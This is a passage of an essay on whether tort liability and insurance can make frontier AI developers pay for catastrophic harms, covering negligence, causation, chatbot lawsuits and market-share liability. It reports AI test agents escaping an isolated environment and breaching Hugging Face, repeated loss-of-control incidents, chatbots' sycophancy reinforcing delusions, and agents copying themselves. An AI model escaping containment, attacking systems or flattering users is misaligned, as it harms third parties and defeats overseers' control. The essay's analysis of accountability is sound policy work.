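# Whether Liability and Insurance Can Make AI Developers Bear the Cost of Catastrophic Harms

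## How lawsuits and insurance are supposed to make developers careful

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm wrongfully caused to others, apart from any contract. Liability insurance shifts that duty, up to a set amount, to an insurer in exchange for a premium. Drivers, manufacturers and employers already face liability and insure against it. Some legal scholars argue that liability and insurance could also make frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, more careful. They reason that if developers have to pay for the damage their systems do, and insurers charge careless developers more than careful ones, then safety will be cheaper than carelessness, and companies will choose it without a regulator telling them how.

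A developer that releases a risky model collects the revenue from it, but if a criminal uses the model to shut down a city's power grid, most of the loss falls on people who never dealt with the developer. Economists call such a cost a negative externality. Their usual remedy is to make the party that creates a risk bear, or "internalize", its expected cost, so that it weighs that cost in its decisions. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats this externality as the core policy problem of frontier AI.

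Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, and Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that this alone can give a seller enough reason to be careful. Victims who are strangers to the seller can't exert this pressure, because they aren't buying anything from the seller or negotiating a contract. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of an AI model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The price customers were willing to pay would not have reflected that risk in advance.

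### What a firm spends on care

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the textbook form of the theory in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). In one of his examples, an accident would cost its victims 100. With no care, the chance of the accident is 15%, so the expected loss (the chance times the amount) is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the chance to 10%. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. The cost of care plus the expected loss is therefore 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. Moderate care is best for society because it has the lowest total. High care would prevent more accidents, but it costs 3 more than moderate care and reduces the expected loss by only 2.

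An injurer who never pays for accidents takes no care at all, since care costs money and brings nothing back. An injurer who pays the full 100 every time faces exactly society's totals, and picks moderate care out of self-interest. In general terms, the firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

x + p(x)L

where p(x) is the chance of harm, which falls as x rises, and L is the loss. Compensatory damages, the money a court awards to make good the victim's actual loss, are what put L into the firm's own accounts. (Punitive damages go beyond the victim's loss, to punish or deter.)

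Damages also help the victim, but litigation is an expensive way to do that. Estimates that Shavell cites put the administrative costs at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. Insurance that victims buy for themselves would compensate them for less. So the economic case for liability has to rest largely on its making people more careful.

Real firms do not expect to pay L each time something goes wrong. A more honest version of the firm's problem is to minimize

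x + p(x) · s · min(A, rL)

Here s is the chance that a suit succeeds, r is the share of the loss that the law compensates, and A is the firm's reachable assets. The "min" means that the firm pays the compensable loss or A, whichever is smaller. A firm whose assets are less than the damages it may owe is judgment-proof. Once damages exceed its assets, a worse disaster doesn't increase what it pays.

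Suppose a $6m precaution would cut the chance of a $200m harm from 10% to 5%. The precaution prevents $10m of expected loss, so it is worthwhile for society. The firm's incentive to take it depends on how much of that loss the firm expects to pay.

| Situation | Expected payment if the harm happens | Saving from the precaution | Worth $6m to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every victim recovers in full | $200m | $10m | Yes |
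| Half the victims recover | $100m | $5m | No |
| 80% chance of a successful suit, 70% of the loss compensated | $112m | $5.6m | No |
| Certain suit, full compensation, but only $90m in assets | $90m | $4.5m | No |

The firm will pay for the precaution only if it expects a bill above $120m. In the third row, either shortfall alone would leave the precaution worth buying, but the two multiply, and together they reduce the expected bill too far for the firm to buy it.

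Part of the shortfall in s comes from suits that nobody files. Victims sue when their loss exceeds the cost of suing, without considering how the threat of a suit would make injurers more careful. In an example of Shavell's, a harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which reduces its chance to 1%. A suit costs 200, so no victim would bring one. The injurer knows this and takes no care, and society loses 100. If the threat of a suit were credible, the injurer would take care, and the total expected cost, including the rare lawsuit, would be 4.

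Courts could in principle make up for a low s by raising the award. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that if injurers pay for only a fraction q of the harm they do, damages of 1/q times the harm restore the right incentive. With a one-in-two chance of paying, the firm in the example would have to owe $400m for a $200m harm, which works only if it has $400m.

### Negligence and strict liability

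The two main forms of liability are negligence, under which an injurer pays for the harm it caused only if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, under which it pays regardless. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

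In theory, negligence and strict liability lead to the same precautions. If a court in Shavell's first example demands moderate care, the injurer can spend 3 and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay 15, so it spends the 3. Moderate care still leaves a 10% chance of an accident, with an expected loss of 10. Under negligence the victims bear that loss and the injurer pays only 3, while under strict liability the injurer bears both, for a total of 13. An activity worth 8 to the injurer will therefore go ahead under negligence even though it costs society 13. Economists call this the problem of the activity level. For an AI developer, the activity is training or releasing a model at all, and Weil thinks courts would rarely examine that choice. He compares it to a car accident, after which a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth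 the danger to others or whether the driver needed such a large car.

A negligence court can also require only precautions that it can observe and evaluate. Shavell's example of one that is hard to observe is how often a driver glances at the mirror. In his 2008 entry, he adds research and development to the precautions that a standard of care tends to miss. This matters for AI because, if nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, following established practice may not be enough, and a developer that follows it has little legal reason to look for something better. In the formula, s drops sharply once the firm meets the court's standard. Strict liability keeps s high and leaves the search for precautions to the firm. It also simplifies the court's task, because the court has to establish what harm the firm caused but not what the right level of care would have been.

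### What insurance adds

A firm that buys liability insurance pays a fixed premium instead of facing an uncertain liability. A fair premium equals the insurer's expected payout. For the firm in the example, full cover for the $200m harm would cost $20m without the precaution and $10m with it. If the insurer can see the precaution, the firm will spend $6m on it to save $10m, just as it would without insurance. Shavell shows more generally that full insurance preserves the incentive to take care when insurers can observe care and price it.

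If the insurer cannot see the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, so a fully covered firm gains nothing by spending $6m on it. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers respond by leaving part of the loss with the customer. They may set a policy limit, the most they will pay. With a limit of $100m, the firm still bears $100m of the loss. The precaution then saves it only $5m, so it still declines to buy it. With a limit of $50m, the saving rises to $7.5m and the firm buys the precaution, provided it could pay the other $150m. Insurers also write exclusions, clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover. The firm then bears that loss itself, again provided it has the assets to pay.

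Insurance can make a developer careful only if the developer expects to be held liable. A liability insurer pays when its customer is liable, so a firm that expects no successful claims has no reason to buy a policy or to take precautions that would lower its premium. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this objection in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on that report. They were responding to a passage suggesting that incentives to buy insurance might by themselves lead AI companies to internalize the costs they impose on society. They argued that requiring insurance would not solve the problem either, because premiums stop reflecting the danger where gaps in the law, statutory protections or weak enforcement prevent claims. If insurers expected never to pay, a state could require every developer to hold a policy without changing how any of them behaves.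 Weil and Arnold asked the working group to add clear liability rules to the passage, especially for harm to people who do not use the product.

### The optimist case

Weil wants tort law to be central to AI governance. His essay replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had given tort law a supporting role, mostly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrives. He compares AI with climate change, where a tax is the better tool because each ton of carbon dioxide adds a measurable amount to a harm that nobody can trace to a particular emitter. With AI, he thinks nobody can measure how much risk a given training run adds, which rules out a tax, but he expects that investigators will often be able to trace a harm to a particular system and its developer.

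Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who understand the technology better than regulators do. A regulator has to pick precautions in advance, whereas a developer that expects to pay for harm can look for whatever reduces the danger most cheaply. That expectation shapes the developer's conduct before anyone sues, which is why Weil would have legislatures set the rules early instead of leaving courts to work them out case by case.

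These measures could slow useful innovation. Weil replies that strict liability, properly applied, discourages a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. This is not quite right, because a developer captures only part of the benefit from its models but could be liable for all of the harm. Weil accepts that AI may benefit outsiders, but he would pay for those benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes, which a government can direct to useful work. Excusing developers from paying for the damage they cause would subsidize careless and careful projects alike.

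A harder problem is that the p(x) in the formula is the firm's own estimate. Managers who sincerely think disaster is impossible will see no savings in preventing it, however much courts would award. To address this, Weil proposes that legislatures require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could persuade neither an insurer nor its own investors to take on a system's financial risk could not deploy it. For catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for, he would add punitive damages in near misses, which are incidents that did limited harm but could easily have been far worse.

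Part of the industry has supported the general idea, at least when the alternative was a statute. In a letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047, a frontier AI bill, Anthropic favored a focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". But the company wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe only if their safety protocols fell short of best practices or relevant standards and that shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Weil objected that this would protect a developer whose best practices were not good enough.

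The belief that insurers can improve on their customers' judgment comes from older work on cars, workplaces and consumer products. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can act as private safety regulators, and sometimes better ones than governments. The condensed version published by the Cato Institute gives the commercial reasons. Once an insurer has collected the premium, it keeps the money it would have paid out for any accident it prevents. An insurer that finds a cheap precaution can also require it, charge less than its rivals and win their customers. A premium that varies with conduct works much like a tax on risk. The insurer prices each safety measure, and the customer decides whether that measure is worth buying in its own circumstances.

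Insurers can encourage customers to be careful in ways other than setting premiums. Before selling a policy, they can demand detailed disclosures and inspect the site. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to examine how a landfill is built. Insurers also pool claims data, so each learns about more accidents than any one customer will experience. The car insurance industry funds an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and many fire codes began as insurers' standards. After a loss, an insurer can refuse to pay a customer who lied on the application. Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that insurance can reduce moral hazard as well as create it.

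Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurance can make a firm's conduct safer only under two conditions. First, the firm must either misjudge the cost of its accidents, for example through overconfidence, or not face the full cost, for example because it has too few assets to pay for the damage. Second, the insurer's monitoring must reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

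For the optimists to be right, several things must be true together. Victims must have claims that courts will uphold and that cover most of their losses. Either the developer or an insurer with a high enough limit must be able to pay those claims. Because the terms of the formula are multiplied, a developer with enormous assets still expects to pay nothing if no claim against it is enforceable. The insurer must also know enough about what goes on inside the developer to base its premium on it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that requiring firms to insure tends to improve their care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they cannot.

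## What a victim must prove against an AI developer

A person who sues a developer for negligence in a US court has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, that the harm was a foreseeable enough result (proximate cause), and that the loss is of a kind the law compensates. State courts made most of these rules, so they differ between states, and judges have only begun to apply them to general-purpose AI. RAND's 2024 primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, examines what these rules mean for developers whose models inflict large-scale harm or help other people inflict it.

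### Duty and breach

Duty is usually the easiest element to prove when someone is physically hurt. Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owes reasonable care to the people it endangers, including strangers. The duty is much narrower when the harm is only financial or emotional. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to widen it so that victims can recover for such harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

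To prove breach, the victim normally has to name a precaution the developer should have taken and didn't. This is easy if the developer left a dangerous model on an unprotected server and a criminal copied it. But if the model deceived its user for no apparent reason, the victim's expert may be unable to say which change in training would have prevented the deception, because even the developer's own engineers may not know. Arguing that the developer shouldn't have released the model at all would rarely help.

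Ramakrishnan proposes to borrow a rule from product liability. When a new car's brakes fail and nothing else explains it, courts let the jury infer that the car was defective. He would let a jury infer negligence when a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of the safety people could legitimately expect. The victim would then need no further evidence of what the developer did wrong. He wants courts to make this change, so victims can't count on it yet.

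A developer will often reply that it did what its competitors do, which helps its case but doesn't settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sending tugs to sea without working radios, which would have warned the crews of a storm, even though most tug lines didn't supply radios.

### Causation

The victim must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the breach, and "probably" means a chance above 50%. That is hard when the model made a crime easier without being the only way to commit it. Suppose that 10% of would-be poisoners succeed with a search engine and 15% succeed with a model. Of every 15 successful poisonings with the model, 10 would have happened anyway, so the chance that the model made the difference in any one case is one in three. Every victim loses, although the model increased the number of poisonings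 by half. If p₀ is the chance of harm without the model and p₁ the chance with it, victims can win on this kind of evidence only if

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ > 1/2

which means that the model has to more than double the risk. And the victim has to connect the harm to the breach as well as to the model, by showing that the missing safeguard would have stopped this particular criminal.

Proximate cause is the main difficulty when a third party misuses a model. Courts once tended to hold that a stranger's crime ended the liability of anyone whose earlier carelessness had contributed to the harm. Many will now hold a defendant liable if its conduct was careless because it risked such a crime, as when a company leaves explosives in an unlocked shed and a thief takes them. A developer would be in a similar position if it released a model after its own tests showed the model could help make a biological weapon.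 Liability is less clear when nobody predicted how a model would cause harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, asks courts to adopt a "capacious" idea of foreseeability for such cases. Without one, developers would escape liability for the most novel failures, which are also the hardest to guard against.

### Compensable damage

Negligence law generally doesn't compensate people who lose money without suffering injury or property damage. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a city's power grid, a patient whose ventilator stops has a compensable injury, but a restaurant that only loses a week's customers usually doesn't. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), holding that local businesses couldn't recover in negligence for the trade they lost after a huge leak from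 a gas storage site drove thousands of residents from their homes. Judges fear that such claims would have no natural limit, but the rule gives a developer no reason to account for these losses, which may be most of the cost of a cyberattack on infrastructure. In the formula for the firm's incentives, the rule lowers r, the share of the loss that the law compensates.

Damages for death are incomplete too. Wrongful-death statutes mostly pay for what the survivors have lost, such as income and companionship, and leave out the value of life to the person who died. Weil suggests changing what courts can award for loss of life. (Some harms leave no individual plaintiff at all.)

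### Products, services and Section 230

Victims can also sue under product liability, where a seller can be strictly liable for an injury that a defective product causes. When the alleged defect is in the design, though, most courts ask whether a safer design was available at reasonable cost, which repeats much of the negligence inquiry. California also lets victims argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

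These rules cover products but not services, and courts haven't decided which a chatbot is. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida treated one as a product because the allegations concerned particular design features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service". Even if OpenAI loses that argument, product liability fits poorly when an unreleased model causes catastrophic harm during internal testing, because it covers products that a company has put on the market.

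Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. If a user posts a libel on a social network, for example, the network generally isn't liable. But a chatbot composes its own answers, and Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites a Moody's Analytics report that AI companies may get less protection because they materially contribute to the content. According to National Law Review, the defense is unlikely to succeed, partly because plaintiffs now attack the system's design instead of what it wrote, but the publication still listed the question as unsettled in May 2026. Section 230 is even less relevant when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaks into a computer, because the victim isn't complaining about anything published.

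### The chatbot suits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and in May 2025 the court let most of her claims go forward. The judge allowed the company to assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's speech, but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. In January 2026, the company and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

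Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn users, and that the company was negligent. Their case had no reported verdict by late 2026. Many similar suits followed, and in February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated. The plaintiffs in those cases say that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing, and that its "sycophantic design", a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts.

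Plaintiffs kept filing new claims in the autumn. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two for adults who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reported that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued later that month because ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. By November, at least eight states were also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and adults, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

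Most of these plaintiffs are users or their families. Cases in which a chatbot user harmed someone else are more informative about catastrophic risk. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal suit duplicated the state suit, but a judge refused to dismiss it in April 2026, so both cases could continue. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported his reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging harm to others was a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm.

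Families and survivors of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have brought suits that test proximate cause more directly. OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from it (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). It also said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the court accepts that OpenAI could not have foreseen the shooting, victims of larger crimes committed with a model's help will have a hard precedent to overcome, at least in Florida.

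### The Hugging Face breach, element by element

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models got onto the internet and broke into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as City & State PA (2026) reported. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

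If Hugging Face sued for negligence, it could probably prove breach. It wouldn't need to explain why the models misbehaved, because the missing precautions are ordinary ones, such as a test environment with no route to the internet and monitoring that halts a test when agents get out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of agents escaping while it assured the public that the testing was under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's spokesman answered that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. That is not a complete defense, because under *The T.J. Hooper* a company can be negligent even when it follows its industry's usual practice.

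The case for causation looks even stronger. No outside criminal chose the target, and Bonta notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so it could hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, has asked OpenAI to release complete traces of the models' activity. In a lawsuit, he could ask the court to order their release.

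The loss is the weakest part of a hacked company's claim, because the company mostly spends staff time and money on investigating and repairing its systems, and a court may call that purely economic. Hugging Face could answer that the agents damaged its property by uploading malicious files. It could also sue for trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with someone's belongings, but the California Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that the tort protects a computer system only against damage or impairment.

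California's computer-access statute fits better, because it lets the owner of a computer sue for losses from unauthorized access. But it applies to someone who gains access knowingly, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. An employer usually pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but software isn't legally an employee, and a court would have to decide whether the agents' goal counts as the company's own.

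Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI. Delangue called the attack a crime but asked OpenAI to contribute $100m of computing power for cyber defenses. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought he was hinting that his company was too small to fight a frontier developer in court. The $100m was for future defenses and doesn't measure what Hugging Face lost. Others have gone to court.

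| Possible plaintiff | Main legal theory | Loss | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Computer-access statute, trespass, negligence | Investigation, repair, damaged systems | Has not sued |
| Users whose data the agents exposed, if any | Negligence, privacy | Misuse of their data | No reported suit |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | Unfair competition | Staff time diverted to the incident | Sued on 29 September; OpenAI says the suit has no merit |
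| State of California | Public nuisance, unfair competition | None of its own | Sued on 16 November; no ruling yet |

LASST says it was not itself hacked, Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face* reported. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs who have lost money or property sue over business practices that break another law, in this case the computer-access statute. To show such a loss, LASST claims it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the breach, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. California's highest court accepted diverted staff time as a loss of this kind in a 2023 case between the California Medical Association and Aetna. But private plaintiffs can't win damages under the Unfair Competition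 Law, and LASST is asking for an order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops its models.

California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Counting 80 incidents as one violation each would bring the penalties to $200,000 per defendant. A court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer misled, but the total would depend on how it counts, not on how much harm the breach did or could have done. The best-documented case of an AI system attacking a stranger has yet to produce a claim for the victim's loss, and without one no court can add punitive damages for the near miss.

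Other incidents in 2026 also created potential plaintiffs. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and its agents compromised the company's own infrastructure. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

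### Whether developers should be strictly liable

Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which carries strict liability, so victims would not have to prove breach. Under the usual test, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the first requirement is easy to meet. The dispute will be over whether reasonable care is enough to control the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail, because careful handling could have prevented the leak. A developer would likewise argue that care could have prevented agents from escaping a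 test environment. That argument would be harder to make about a model's hidden goals, since nobody has shown that any amount of care reliably prevents them. The test also covers only physical harm, so it would do little for Hugging Face.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with the changes described above, partly because it takes account of a model's benefits to outsiders, which Weil would leave to grants and prizes. If medical researchers use a model to save thousands of lives and another customer uses it to make a poison, a negligence court can weigh the lives saved in deciding whether releasing the model was reasonable, but under strict liability they don't count.

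He also warns that the threat of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their own models, because a worrying test result may become evidence against them in a lawsuit. Society depends on developers to find these risks, and he doesn't think any change in liability rules can remove the problem. He concludes that government institutions or independent experts must check, before anyone is hurt, how developers investigate and reduce risk.

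Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability works against victims' interests. Many tort scholars think AI is too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect, so they favor strict enterprise liability, which makes commercial suppliers strictly liable for the injuries their systems cause. Geistfeld replies that most victims already have health insurance or other cover of their own. If the supplier also buys liability insurance for the same injuries, people pay for cover twice, through their own premiums and through the price of the product.

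Suppose that AI injuries cost each customer $10 a year on average, that customers' own insurance covers this, and that hardly anyone can prove negligence. Strict liability makes suppliers more careful and reduces that cost to $8. Suppliers now need insurance to pay victims that $8. If each dollar paid to victims requires another dollar for legal fees and administration, suppliers add $16 to the price. Customers may get $8 of it back, as a second payment after an injury or as lower health premiums, but they still pay $8 in legal fees and administration to reduce injury costs by $2. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability would be worth having if it prevented enough injuries to cover the extra cost of insurance.

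His argument works best for ordinary injuries to users, such as those caused by a chatbot's bad medical advice, and is much weaker for catastrophes. The victims of an attack on a power grid may never have bought anything from the developer, and their losses may far exceed what their own insurance covers. Preventing even a small chance of such an attack could also be worth more than the added insurance cost. Strict liability limited to catastrophic physical harm would avoid most of the duplication he describes, but it would still exclude purely economic losses unless courts or legislatures changed that rule too.

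Judges may hear more about these objections than about Weil's proposal. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law that US courts often follow. It has a project on civil liability for AI, and The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan as the project's reporters, the scholars who draft the text.

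## Harms that leave no one to sue

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters only if somebody can bring a case. For some harms nobody can, so s, the chance that a suit succeeds, is close to zero even if the developer is rich. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that decide whether liability or regulation controls a danger better, and one of them is the chance that the injurer will never be sued. With AI, that chance is high if the harm wipes out the possible plaintiffs or the courts, if nobody can tell whose system caused it, if no individual has a claim worth bringing, or if the defendant is abroad or is a government.

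### No plaintiff and no court

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable". Human extinction is one, and so is a disaster that leaves people alive but without a working legal system. (He also includes damages too large for any defendant to pay, but there the obstacle is the developer's assets.)

Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100bn and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected gain is $50bn. With eight billion people alive, the expected death toll is 8,000, which comes to $80bn at $10m a life, roughly the value US regulators use. Society should refuse this gamble even without counting future generations. But the company's expected legal bill for extinction is zero, because no one would be left to sue. It would lose its own business too, but for a company worth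 $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million chance of that is an expected loss of only $1m.

Courts can't solve this problem by raising damages, a remedy Shavell suggests for injurers who pay only some of the time, because no multiplier works when injurers never pay. Weil told a commenter who had suggested dividing liability among more defendants that this wouldn't help either if nobody is alive to sue or be sued. The gap is large if Weil is right that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation wouldn't be feasible. He proposes punitive damages for near misses to try to fill it.

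### No identifiable defendant

Hugging Face detected and contained the July 2026 attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. The victim of an AI agent can see what the agent did, and the company hosting the model has logs showing which account used it, but neither can link the actions to the account alone.

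Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorized investigator plant distinctive content where the agent will read it, then ask hosting companies to search their logs for that content. This could work against many criminals, because they too rely on hosted models for the best capabilities. It can't work if a criminal runs a stolen or open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) on his own computers, because no outside company then has a log. Unless investigators recover the software, the victim may be unable to show whose model it was. A developer whose poor security let thieves copy its model might therefore never be sued by the people the thieves hurt.

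Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods can trace individual incidents, but each investigation takes time and cooperation between organizations, and agents may cause incidents faster than investigators can handle them. Anonymity may therefore protect developers more from claims over thousands of small attacks than from a claim over one catastrophe, which governments would spend heavily to investigate.

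Tracing a harm to its source is even harder when many AI systems contribute to it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult another company's model and send out cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody recognizes the agent that approved the connection.

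*No One to Blame* (2026) notes that AI systems cannot be defendants, so the contractor can't sue the agents. Arbel and colleagues propose changing that by creating "algorithmic corporations", which humans would own and AI systems would run. These could hold property and be sued, and a digital certificate would tie each of their legal acts to the owners. The certificate would help with contracts and purchases, where the other side can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't have one. But an agent can break into a computer without a certificate, because it doesn't need the agreement of the computer's owner.

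Joint and several liability helps if the victim can identify at least one contributor. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole judgment from any defendant who is liable for the injury, and that defendant then has to pursue the others for their shares. If one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third sells it, the victim can sue the richest for the full amount. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, would apply the rule to everyone who shared control of an agent. In some states, though, a victim can collect from each defendant only that defendant's own share. The victim also still has to prove a case against the company she sues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may be difficult, partly because developers don't publish full information about how they manage risk.

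### Market-share liability

Sometimes a victim knows what kind of product hurt her but not who made it. Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent a miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumor that she blamed on the drug. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and she couldn't find out which had made her mother's pills.

California already had a rule for a simpler version of this problem. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired toward the plaintiff, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The court held each hunter liable for the whole injury unless he could prove he hadn't caused it. Both possible culprits were in court in that case, whereas Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, and perhaps none of the five had made the pills.

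In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that the plaintiff could sue if she brought in the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its own share, unless it could prove that it had not made the pills her mother took. Justice Mosk, writing for the majority, reasoned that each company would then pay for roughly the harm its own product had caused. The dissent objected that a company might have to pay even though it had probably not caused the plaintiff's injury.

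Lior thinks the rule suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models are similar, and some harms will appear only years later. The rule might also encourage developers to keep better records of where their models go. But she acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use it for anything except DES, largely because few other products are interchangeable. Page (2019) recounts in *Write This Down* that even in the DES cases, only some courts adopted it.

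The courts' insistence on identical products makes economic sense. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and untraceable agents cause $100m of damage a year, $90m using the careless developer's model and $10m using the careful developer's. Under market-share liability, each developer pays $50m. If the careful developer prevents all $10m of its own damage, the total falls to $90m and each pays $45m, so the careful developer saves only half of the loss it prevented and its rival saves the other half. In general, a developer saves only its market share of any loss it prevents. This mattered less with DES, because the companies all used one formula and none could make a safer pill.

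Market share is also a poor guide to which model a criminal used. Criminals will prefer models with weak safeguards, and a developer that gives its model away has no sales from which to calculate a share. Developers of hosted models could often clear themselves by searching their logs, but developers of open-weight models have no logs of what their users do.

Mosk declined to go further and hold every DES maker liable for following the same inadequate safety standard. In 1972, a federal court had allowed a similar theory against six makers of blasting caps, who made up nearly the whole US industry and had left some safety work to their trade association. Frontier AI developers are also few, so the theory might seem to fit them, but they would have a reason to stop working together on safety if doing so exposed them to liability for each other's accidents.

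### No individual claim

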